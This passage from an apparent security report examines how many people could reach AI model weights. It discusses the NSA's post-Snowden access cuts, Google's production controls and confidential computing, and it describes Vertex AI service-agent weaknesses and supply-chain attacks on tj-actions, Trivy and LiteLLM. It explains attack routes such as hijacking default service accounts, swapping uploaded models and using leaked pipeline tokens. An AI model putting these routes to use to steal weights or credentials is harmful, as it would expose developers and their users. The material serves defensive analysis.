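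A company might also worry that publishing its control paths would help thieves. That is a good reason to withhold details such as a table showing that one evaluation runner accounts for most of the exposure, but a single total would reveal little more than a headcount does. The company could share those details with an outside reviewer. Anthropic already promises to give at least one reviewer an almost unredacted risk report if the report covers its most capable models and the public version omits important information.

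Finally, the headcount may be accurate. If two people must approve every change to code, infrastructure and permissions that could expose the weights, and nobody can bypass this rule, then no engineer acting alone can use a machine identity to reach the weights. The effective human count would then include only people with personal access. A developer could state that it meets this condition, and an auditor could look for exceptions. Anthropic's 2024 plan was a step towards meeting it, but outsiders can't tell how close the company has come, because it acknowledged exceptions in 2025 and redacted caveats in 2026.

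## Replacing people's access with automation at the NSA and at Google

To prevent anyone from reaching its weights alone, a developer has to take away access that people use in their daily work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Google have both tried to do this with other sensitive data by having software do that work. Google's approach also resembles newer designs that release model weights only to approved programs.

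### The NSA's plan to cut 90 percent of its system administrators

System administrators maintain an organisation's computers and can often open far more files than other staff. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who leaked classified documents in 2013, had been one of about 1,000 system administrators working for the agency, according to The Fiscal Times.

On 8 August 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent. According to the Washington Times (2013), he reasoned that machines would probably do better than the people the NSA had transferring data and securing networks. HuffPost reported that intelligence agencies were also requiring administrators to have a second person with them when they accessed sensitive data.

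The security writer Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job. He expected the NSA to keep needing thousands of trusted administrators because it has so much computing power. But in *Protecting Against Leakers*, he also called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, and criticised Alexander for doing so too late. Common Dreams (2013) reported the objection that the NSA wanted to remove human conscience from its work. Automation leaves fewer administrators who could leak documents or expose wrongdoing.

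### What the inspector general found

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses behind the leak. The inspector general reported the findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The New York Times obtained a declassified version through a lawsuit and published it in June 2017 (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*).

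The NSA started 40 security initiatives after the leak and told two congressional committees in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven that they considered especially important for controlling insiders.

| Initiative | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Develop a new model for system administration | Effective |
| Count system administrators and remove unneeded privileges | Effective |
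| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may transfer data on removable media | Not effective |

According to the NSA's documents, the reduction in privileged users was complete in July 2013, the month before Alexander's speech. The Department of Defense Inspector General repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after the reduction, but officials couldn't say. They had taken the starting number from a "manually kept spreadsheet" that they no longer had. Motherboard noted that the auditors didn't explain its disappearance.

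Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from some, but not all, of the users who had it, and made those users apply by email to get it back. The NSA reported the resulting count of privileged users as a reduction instead of using it as a baseline. The number then increased steadily through May 2016.

The NSA made a similar mistake with data transfer agents, the people allowed to use removable media to move data on or off a system. Its original list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014, the agency required everyone who wanted this permission to apply. It then compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, and declared a reduction. The number of approved agents rose over the following year, although the auditors' table gives cumulative totals, which may not subtract people who gave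 up the permission.

The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious leak and had greatly reduced its risks. One official said the agency had meant to identify and vet all its data transfer agents, not to reduce their number. However, the agency had recorded a reduction. Making people justify their access is useful even if the total stays the same, because the agency learns who has it.

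The audit found that the NSA couldn't document a fall in the number of privileged users, and that the number later rose. It doesn't show whether Alexander achieved the 90 percent cut in system administrators, because privileged users are a broader group and the declassified version omits the numbers, including the target for privileged users.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's follow-up audit, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is almost entirely redacted. Its visible recommendations include identifying every device on the agency's network and every desktop computer, which suggests that the NSA still lacked a complete inventory more than four years after the leak.

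An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it guesses that 150 people can reach its weights, then searches its permissions properly and finds 75. If it announces that it has halved access, the claim is false, because nobody has lost access. To show a reduction, it needs two dated counts that use the same definition of control.

The seven initiatives also dealt only with people's access. Software that takes over an administrator's work needs some of the administrator's permissions, so a count of the remaining administrators would leave out anyone who could control that software.

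### Google's rule for changing production systems

Google wanted to prevent accidents as well as deliberate misuse. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives the example of an engineer who means to shut down a service on idle machines but mistypes the machines' name and shuts down machines serving users. A malicious engineer, or an intruder with an engineer's credentials, could do the same on purpose.

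Zero Touch Prod is Google's rule that every change to production, the systems that run its services, must happen in one of three ways:

- Automation makes the change without a person.
- Software checks the change before it takes effect.
- A person uses an emergency procedure that leaves an audit record.

Google's engineers estimated the rule's benefit by defining which outages it might affect, examining a sample of incident reports and extrapolating to the rest. They concluded that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages in scope. Czapiński and Wolafka added that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it. The engineers were promoting the approach, and they had to judge what would have happened under different rules. Their estimate also covers only outages, so it doesn't show how many thefts the rule would prevent.

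Their calculation of how risk grows with the number of people is easier to apply to theft. They assumed that 14 engineers look after each service and that each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is below 1.4 percent for one team, but more than 75 percent for 1,400 engineers looking after 100 services.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what the earlier worked example means for weights.

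If each of the 75 people who could reach the weights on their own had a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 7 percent, compared with about 2 percent for 21 people. The 0.1 percent figure is an assumption, but for any small probability, the risk rises with the number of people.

#### Proxies and temporary access

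Google's engineers originally had direct access to the services they looked after and to the user data behind them. They could also run any program with any configuration. Google began checking where programs came from, but Czapiński and Wolafka explained that an engineer could still shut a service down or return it to an older version with a known security flaw.

Google therefore put "safe proxies" between engineers and services. A proxy is a program that receives an engineer's command, checks it against a policy and carries it out if the policy allows. Google describes how this works when an engineer wants to stop a job:

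1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, because the servers refuse direct administrative connections outside emergencies.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may make it.
3. The proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group.
4. It runs the command and returns the result.

The proxy carries out each request on the engineer's behalf, not under a role of its own, which helps prevent the confused deputy problem. Google still lists the proxy as a central machine that an adversary could take over, and warns that mistakes in the proxy's policy can cause errors. Anyone who can change that policy on their own could also give themselves access.

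Google gives temporary access to people who need more than a fixed set of commands. Each service runs under a production role, a type of machine identity. Members of the role can read its data and run code with its authority, so each member has a control path to whatever the role can reach. Google replaces permanent membership with the right to request temporary membership. If a colleague approves the request, the engineer joins the role, typically for less than a day.

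For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The one exception is for lockouts, when the normal methods of access have failed. Google stores the keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them. An AI developer that copied this design would have to include in its effective human count anyone who could obtain such keys alone.

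### How Binary Authorization for Borg checks a job

Proxies limit what people can do to a running service, but an engineer might still start a new program under the service's identity. Kubernetes allows this within a namespace. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Borg, the orchestrator Google built to run its programs, launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. People couldn't approve that many launches, so the check on each one has to be automatic.

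Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process:

1. An engineer writes a change to the code. At least one other engineer reviews it, and the owners of the affected system must approve it.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program. It signs a certificate that records the source code, the other software that went into the program and a digital fingerprint of the result.
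3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program under the service's identity.
4. Borg's central controller checks the request against a policy for that identity. By default, the program must be traceable to code in an approved part of Google's repository, and its configuration must have gone through the same review process as code.
5. If the request passes, the controller gives the job a certificate that proves its identity to other services. Otherwise, Borg doesn't start the job.
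6. At least once a day, the system checks running jobs against the current policy and alerts the owners to any violations.

The controller makes this check even if the person asking has permission to run the service. If Google's system protected eval-reader, none of the 60 engineers who can edit the evaluation script could alone run an altered version under that identity. Configurations also need review, because an engineer could otherwise leave the code unchanged and configure the program to send its output somewhere else.

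In the worked example, a check like this on all the machine identities would remove access for the 64 people who can reach the weights only by controlling a machine identity. Eight people with personal permission and three administrators would remain, so the effective human count would fall from 75 to 11. This assumes that the 11 can't bypass the check for anyone else, and that the check has no exceptions.

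#### Who can still change what runs

Two engineers can still add harmful code if one writes it and the other approves it, knowingly or through carelessness. Google also admits that it often doesn't have the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. Google treats each policy change as a code change that needs review, which makes it harder for one person to change a policy alone. Google says it tightly controls the systems that enforce the policies, but doesn't say how many people could alter those systems.

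In an emergency, a developer can use a special setting to run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a reason, and the system saves a reference to a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google's description doesn't mention a second approval for this setting, although its most critical services require one for emergency access. If one person can use the setting alone, the system makes theft easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. In the worked example, letting all ten people who control the serving system use the setting alone would raise the count from 11 to 19.

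Some services have exceptions to the normal policy. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit some kinds of work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses other controls there, which it doesn't describe. This is the exception that matters most for model weights, because researchers may change an experiment many times a day and can't always wait for a colleague to review it. If the developer in the worked example applied the check to everything except the evaluation runner, the effective human count would fall only from 75 to 65.

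Having the runner send its test questions to the serving system, as suggested earlier, would reduce the problem. Google already separates jobs in a related way, running its least protected programs on development machines, away from the machines that handle sensitive data, so that a compromise in an experiment can't easily spread to them.

Google (2019) said that the check had reduced insider risk when it announced its first public description of the system. It later included the main ideas in SLSA, the framework that Anthropic's build pipeline uses to verify software. But Google's descriptions don't give the number of people who could reach a service before and after the change, so outsiders can't measure the reduction. Czapiński and Wolafka recommended tracking the number of people in production groups and how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Such records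 would have given the NSA the starting number it lacked.

### Releasing weights only to approved software

Even if only reviewed code can run, the machine's administrator may be able to read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running a program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read.

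Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way. (Pattern Labs is a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular.) The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service. The serving program then has to prove what it is before it gets the key:

1. As the program starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
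2. The hardware signs a statement that contains this measurement and a temporary public key for the program. This step is known as attestation.
3. The program sends the statement to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with those it has approved.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

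The accelerators need protection too, because they do most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between the processor and the accelerators. The accelerators release session keys only after attestation succeeds, and the weights stay protected in memory and in transit.

Google's Binary Authorization stops an engineer from running unapproved code under a service's identity. Confidential computing with attestation also stops the people who run the machines from looking inside an approved program. It could therefore remove the cloud companies' staff from the effective human count, though not the people who decide which programs are approved. The dispute over whether Anthropic's definition of an insider includes cloud staff would then matter less.

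| Who could still obtain the weights | Why | What Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend |
|---|---|---|
| People who can edit the key service's policy | They can approve another program or themselves | Restrict editing, or run the key service inside the protected environment |
| People who write the serving program | They can add code that leaks the weights | Let every party inspect the source code |
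| People who control the build system | They can add code that isn't in the source | Have other parties build the program and compare the results |
| People who can run a retired version with a known flaw | The key service may still approve it | Remove its approval when retiring it |
| People who can read an unencrypted original or backup | They don't need the key | Destroy unencrypted copies, or train inside a protected environment |

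The policy deserves the most attention because a single edit can undo the rest of the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, access depends on authorization in the policy rather than on knowing the key. An administrator who can change the policy alone therefore belongs in the effective human count.

Where the key service runs determines who that administrator is. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but the provider and the developer's own cloud administrators may be able to bypass or change its policy. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, which removes the cloud administrators' power over the policy but requires difficult engineering. It can also put the service inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require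 this last option.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the AI model's owner defines the approved measurements, a key-release authority applies the policy, and a platform operator runs the machines without access to the keys or the unencrypted weights. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator, flaws in the serving program or physical attacks.

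The AI developer Cohere sells a service that uses similar hardware to hide customers' prompts and responses from its own staff. Cohere's *Security Model* says customers don't have to trust Cohere, but they must trust the hardware makers, Intel's attestation service and the build pipeline that registers approved measurements. Cohere makes this pipeline open source so others can check it. The service protects customers' data rather than weights, but a developer protecting weights would depend on the same components.

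#### Serving is easier to protect than research

A serving program suits this approach because it changes relatively rarely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one well-designed program can load many models, so a developer could review each new version carefully and approve a short list of measurements. An evaluation script that changes daily would need a new approval each time. If researchers could approve their own scripts, the protection would barely reduce the number of people who could reach the weights.

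Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to serving and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that a developer might keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly, but they leave the design of such a training system to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance, and warns that running a model inside a protected environment isn't enough by itself.

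A developer can also keep the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This gives a thief less time to use the service and makes unexpected requests easier to notice. The approach works better for a model with a few long-running servers than for one whose servers start and stop all day.

### Fewer people with more power

Automation removes access that people have only because their jobs once required it. It also makes mistakes easier to correct. Czapiński and Wolafka argue that engineers need to fix a fault in automation only once, whereas teams keep changing, and newcomers can repeat old mistakes. With fewer people to supervise, a company can also afford stricter checks on each one. Schneier estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs, which is easier to justify for a team of ten than for the whole engineering department.

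The objection to replacing people's access with automation is that the remaining people gain more power. Lees and Chuvakin recommend a central team because a team that controls the path to production can set rules for every project, including future ones. An intruder who took over that team's systems might be able to weaken the rules for all of those projects.

Suppose that a company automates the work of the 1,400 engineers in Google's example, leaving a central team of 14 in control of all 100 services, and that a major mistake by any of the 14 stops every service. The chance of at least one major outage falls from about 75 percent to 1.4 percent. But the expected number of services affected stays at about 1.4, because each outage now stops 100 services instead of one.

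For a single set of weights, by contrast, concentrating access in fewer people doesn't make a theft any worse, because a thief needs only one copy and each of the 75 people in the worked example can already take all of it. Cutting the number to 11 lowers the chance of a theft. Concentration becomes a problem if the same small team controls the weights of every model, or can also alter the logs used to detect a theft.

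It also becomes a problem if the central team did not already have access to the weights. Suppose the developer in the worked example moves all its jobs to a platform run by 12 such engineers, any of whom can change its policy alone. The effective human count would be 23: the eight people with personal permission, the three administrators and the 12 engineers. That is far better than 75, but more than half of the 23 would have gained access through the automation. Requiring a second approval for every policy change would bring the count down to 11.

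## A training service whose account could read other models

Instead of building its own platform for running jobs, a company can rent Google's Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in Google's documentation) to train and serve its own models. The platform needs machine identities that can read customers' data and models, and Google creates them. Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a customer's employees could use these identities to read much more than their own permissions allowed.

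### Accounts that the cloud provider creates

Google's services act for customers through service agents. Google usually creates a service agent when a customer first uses a service. Many service agents automatically receive a role in the customer's project, the area of Google Cloud that holds their data and programs.

Customers can easily overlook these accounts. Google Cloud doesn't include them in a project's list of service accounts, because it creates them outside the project. The web page that shows who has access to the project also hides them, even if they have a role there, until an administrator ticks a box to include roles granted by Google. They can also appear in the access policy behind that page, so an auditor who exports the policy may find accounts with direct read access that someone looking at the page would miss.

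The list can also change without any employee granting a permission. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google can introduce new service agents at any time, even for services that a customer already uses. Google grants them permissions automatically through a separate account that appears only in audit logs. A security team can watch the logs for that account and add each new service agent to its graph.

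*BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a security conference, describes AgentMap, a tool that covers 153 Google Cloud services and 200 service agents, with 4,353 permissions. It marks agents whose permissions could help someone gain further privileges. No customer is likely to use all 153 services, but even one agent can have wide access. For example, in projects created before April 2026, the Google APIs Service Agent may automatically have the broad Editor role.

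Employees can't log in as a service agent, so they don't automatically get its access. The danger comes from services that run customers' code under the agent's identity, as Vertex AI does.

### What Unit 42 found in 2024

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the security company that commissioned the survey of machine identities described earlier. In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reported two weaknesses in Vertex AI.

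The first involved custom jobs, which run code the customer supplies. A company might use one to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data. The job ran on Google's machines under an account called the Custom Code Service Agent. In Unit 42's test project, this account could read, write, create and delete all storage locations, read every table in Google's BigQuery database service, and list all service accounts.

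Any user with permission to create custom jobs could gain this access. They didn't need the actAs permission, because the service agent was the default. A security team that searched for everyone with actAs would have missed these users.

The second weakness involved deployment, the step that makes a model available to answer requests. A model on Vertex AI can come with its own software, which runs on the server. Unit 42 found that this software ran under a serving account that could read the stored copies of every model deployed from the same project, including other teams' models. The account had only read permissions, which are enough to copy weights.

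Unit 42 could copy complete machine-learning models this way, along with the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an existing model. Google had disabled the export button on the web page for these language models, but the serving account could still read their adapters. Unit 42 didn't report reaching the weights of the underlying language model, which a thief would also need to run the fine-tuned version. An adapter alone can still reveal sensitive information from the fine-tuning data.

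Someone may deploy a harmful model without knowing that it is harmful. Unit 42 described an outsider who publishes such a model in a public repository, where a data scientist finds it and deploys it at work. It recommended that companies separate test projects from production and let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones.

#### What Google changed

Unit 42 said Google had fixed both weaknesses but didn't describe the fixes. Google's later documentation suggests that the main consequence of the first weakness remains. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* calls the permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" and warns that it "effectively grants editor-level access to other services" in the project, including storage. In 2026, the Custom Code Service Agent's role still let it read, write and delete stored files and export models.

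Google may have fixed a narrower problem. During the same research, Unit 42 used the service agent to download software from Google's internal repositories, which Unit 42's original account couldn't access. Blocking those downloads would have protected Google without changing what a customer's employees could read in their own project.

### Findings from 2026

In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber reported in *Double Agent* that even employees with read-only access could use the Custom Code Service Agent. They examined Vertex AI's support for Ray, a software library that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Google attached the service agent to the cluster's main machine, and anyone with the Vertex AI Viewer role could take full control of that machine. A viewer could therefore read and change files throughout the project's storage. Google replied that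 the service was "working as intended" but asked its product team to consider whether a fix was necessary.

Shparaga and Hasson also found that the service agent couldn't use all of its role's permissions. The role allowed it to create tokens for other service accounts, but the token they obtained from the cluster had a restricted scope, an additional limit on what a token can do, which blocked such requests. A graph drawn only from the role's permissions would show paths to other service accounts that nobody could use with this token, so a security team needs to test important paths as well as look them up.

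Vertex AI's service for running AI agents had a similar problem. Shparaga and Hasson found that a user who could update an agent could act as its service agent and read stored conversations and files. In March, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that the service agent's account could by default read all the storage in a customer's project. Unit 42 had itself deployed the agent as a test, though the title of an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), suggests a real attack.

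Google responded to Unit 42 by revising its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, and confirmed that the service agent couldn't alter the software images that Google uses in production.

#### The serving account again

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), by another Unit 42 researcher, describes the 2026 finding that bears most directly on weights, a flaw in Google's Python software for uploading models. The flaw let an outsider with an ordinary Google Cloud project, and no access to the customer's project, replace a model while the customer was uploading it. If the customer then deployed the replacement, the outsider's code ran under the serving account.

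Hadad found that this account could read files belonging to other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. The account had the same name as the serving account in the 2024 research. Hadad reported the flaw in March 2026, about 16 months after Unit 42 announced that Google had fixed the earlier weaknesses.

Google gave the report its highest severity rating within five days and released fixes on 31 March and 15 April. The uploading software now adds a random value to the name of the default storage location and checks that the location belongs to the customer. These changes stop outsiders from replacing a model this way if customers install the update. They don't change what the serving account can read once someone's code is running under it.

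Google's documentation doesn't make clear how far that access extends. Google Cloud says the serving account can read the model files that the platform supplies to it, and tells customers not to rely on the account having any other permissions. That helps programmers who want to know what will work, but a security team needs a promise that the account can read nothing else.

Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber both sell cloud security products, but Google didn't dispute the access they described. It fixed some of the problems, documented others and defended one as intended behaviour.

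### Who belongs in the count

Suppose a company stores its fine-tuned models in one Vertex AI project and deploys them from there. Six employees have personal permission to read the weights. Another 30 can create custom jobs, 10 can deploy models, and 40 have only the Viewer role. Nobody belongs to two groups, and the example leaves out administrators. The table shows the effective human count under three assumptions about the fixes.

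| Group | Before the 2024 fixes | If the fixes had closed both routes | Based on the 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal permission | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Can create custom jobs | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Can deploy models | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Viewer role only | 0 | 0 | 0, or 40 with a Ray cluster |
| **Effective human count** | **46** | **6** | **46, or 86 with a Ray cluster** |

The named headcount is six throughout. Before the fixes, the hidden share was 1 − (6 ÷ 46), or 87 percent. After the fixes, the 30 still belong in the effective count because of Google's warning about custom jobs. Hadad's test is a reason to keep the ten who can deploy models as well, until somebody shows that the serving account's access has narrowed. A company that read only that Google had fixed the weaknesses might have assumed that its effective count had fallen to six.

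If one data scientist starts a Ray cluster for an experiment, the 40 viewers gain a route to the weights, and the number of people who have one rises from 46 to 86. Nobody has received a new role, so comparing employees' permissions before and after wouldn't reveal the change.

The count can also differ between models in the same project, because the serving account exposes only models that somebody has deployed. For a model that the company has trained but never deployed, the count would exclude the ten people who can only deploy, leaving 36 people if there is no Ray cluster.

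The table leaves out two groups that the company can't count. One is outsiders who might have been able to reach its models through the upload flaw before it installed the April 2026 update. The other is Google employees who can change the service or its accounts.

### How a customer can reduce the number

The company could create its own service accounts, each able to read only one team's models. Google Cloud recommends this for customers who want many users to run jobs in one project with different access. But the new accounts apply only to jobs and deployments that name them, and a custom job that doesn't name one still runs as the Custom Code Service Agent. The company also has to remove that agent's access to the weights or block jobs that use the default. Otherwise, any of the 30 people who can create jobs could leave the setting blank and run a job that can read other teams' models.

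Google's design imposes some other limits:

- When a model processes a stored batch of inputs, the platform still uses a service agent to read storage, even if the customer has set up its own account.
- A project can have at most 20 such accounts per region for each service, so teams in a large company might have to share.
- To use its own account for serving, the customer must give Vertex AI's main service agent administrator rights over that account. The graph then needs an arrow from the service agent to the new account.

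Google Cloud recommends exempting service agents from broad rules that deny access, because its services could otherwise stop working. If a company denied everyone else access to the weights but followed this recommendation, its employees couldn't reach the weights with their own accounts but could still reach them through the service agent.

Separating projects, as Unit 42 advised, avoids much of this difficulty because a service agent created for one project normally works only within that project. Suppose the company moves its finished models to a new project and deletes the old copies. In the new project, the same six employees can read the weights, only four of the ten deployers can deploy models, and nobody can create custom jobs or start a Ray cluster. The effective human count for those models falls from 46 to ten, even if the serving account's access stays the same. The 30 people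 who run custom jobs can keep experimenting in the old project.

### Why this doesn't measure access at a frontier developer

The researchers tested customers' models on a shared platform, mostly in projects they had set up themselves. None of them examined the systems where a frontier developer stores its own weights. A developer that trains on its own cluster may have no service agents there, and one that rents machines from a cloud provider may have removed the agents' default access. The count of 46 therefore illustrates a method and isn't an estimate for any particular developer.

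A frontier developer could still create the same problem on an internal platform by running every training job under one shared account that can read all checkpoints. Researchers who submit jobs may never see the account's name, because the platform attaches the account automatically. A security team can find such accounts by submitting a harmless job with default settings, then checking which identity it runs under and which checkpoints that identity can read.

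## Stolen pipeline secrets and leaked storage tokens

The employees who could use Vertex AI's accounts each had some permission in the project, so a security team could list them. Someone who copies a machine identity's key or token usually needs no permission, because most systems accept the credential from anyone who presents it. Build pipelines have leaked many such credentials in recent years, and employees have published others by accident.

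### The tj-actions component

A build pipeline holds credentials for many other systems and runs code that outsiders wrote. On GitHub, much of this code comes as reusable components called actions. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a proposed change affects. In March 2025, an intruder altered it so that pipelines using it wrote their secrets into their logs, which anyone can read if the project is public.

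*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, publishing tokens and private cryptographic keys among the secrets at risk. CISA told organisations to check every run between 12 and 15 March and replace any secrets they found. The intruder may have got in through an earlier compromise of a second component, which lasted less than two hours on 11 March.

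Three counts of the damage differ widely. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the number of repositories affected. The security company Endor Labs counted the repositories that had leaked secrets, and Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reported the result. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, made its own count.

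| Count | Used the component | Ran it during the attack | Showed signs of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV | Over 23,000 repositories | – | – |
| Endor Labs | 5,416 repositories | 614 repositories | 218 repositories |
| GitGuardian | About 14,000 repositories | 1,104 workflows | 276 workflows |

The 218 repositories are about one percent of OSV's total, but 36 percent of those that Endor Labs found running the component during the attack. Most projects escaped because their pipelines didn't run during that time. Others had specified the component by a fingerprint of its exact code instead of a version label, which its maintainers can move. GitGuardian found this precaution in only 30 percent of the code changes it examined. Both companies relied on public logs, so their counts probably miss private projects. Most of the leaked secrets that Endor Labs found were GitHub tokens that expire within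 24 hours.

A pipeline that specifies a component by version label runs whatever code the label points to that day. The component's maintainers can therefore change what the pipeline does, so an access graph should connect them to anything the pipeline can reach. If a developer's pipeline could read eval-reader's key and used 40 such components with three maintainers each, up to 120 people outside the company would have a path to the weights. Specifying the exact code removes those paths until somebody installs the next version without reviewing it.

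### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Companies run Trivy, an open-source scanner, in their pipelines to look for known security flaws. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, describes how an intruder took it over in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, the intruder used a configuration mistake in Trivy's pipeline to steal a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some, which the intruder kept using.

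On 19 March, the intruder pointed nearly all of one Trivy component's version labels at altered code. They also used aqua-bot, a service account, to make the release automation publish an altered version of the scanner. The team contained the attack after about three hours. By 22 March, the intruder had returned and published two more altered versions on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected images during a window of more than three days.

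Trivy's records would have misled an investigator who trusted the names in them. The release came from aqua-bot, and the intruder had copied the original authors' names and dates onto the altered code. However, the altered code lacked the cryptographic signatures that the originals had.

Nobody has published a count for Trivy as detailed as those for tj-actions. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, gives an estimate of at least 1,000 affected business environments, but doesn't say who made it or how many of them lost secrets. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds in separate pipelines with separate secrets.

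#### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

LiteLLM, one of the projects that ran Trivy, is an open-source tool that lets programs call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Many companies use it as a shared server that stores their keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, points out that an intruder on such a server could obtain all the keys on it.

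On 24 March, five days after the altered Trivy release, someone uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace this to three weaknesses in their pipeline:

- All of its steps shared one environment.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases.
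- The pipeline installed Trivy without specifying an exact version.

The scanning step didn't need any publishing credentials, but the altered scanner could read all of them because they were in the same environment. A review of only what each pipeline step was supposed to do would have missed this.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them three hours after upload. LiteLLM advises users to check their systems if they installed the package without specifying a version during a window of more than five hours. The altered code searched each machine for cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. LiteLLM's official packaged server was safe because it specified exact versions of the software it needed.

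If an AI developer had installed one of these versions on the machine where eval-reader runs, the intruder could have reached the developer's weights through Trivy's release account, LiteLLM's pipeline and then that machine. The developer could have mapped only the last part of this path in advance, because the earlier parts were inside other organisations.

### The key that LiteLLM didn't revoke

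After March, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with separate environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, that pipeline built, signed and published an altered version of the package. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a key that had leaked nearly five months earlier.

On 27 May, an employee published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and put the key on a list of keys to revoke, but nobody revoked it. An intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

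The platform's agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's projects, so the platform needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, which carried all of the owner's access. A service account limited to a few projects would have been enough. GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed a second authentication check, and GitHub didn't repeat that check for sensitive actions. The intruder took the token and used it to obtain others, including those of two engineers.

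LiteLLM's rules for approving changes slowed the intruder down. The intruder tried to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction, which left more conspicuous traces in the logs.

Publishing a release normally required an engineer and a special account that worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, so it could release fixes more often. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Under the relaxed rule, a count of people who can act alone would have excluded both engineers, even though one person holding both their tokens could publish a release. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

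The altered version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23, but the packaged server images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated about 49,000 downloads. This isn't the number of victims, since one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use.

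In response, LiteLLM revoked every token for its internal systems and suppliers and removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation. In November it also stopped signing releases with a stored key (LiteLLM, 2026). The signature on the October release had been valid because the intruder controlled what the pipeline signed.

#### Effects that AI companies have confirmed

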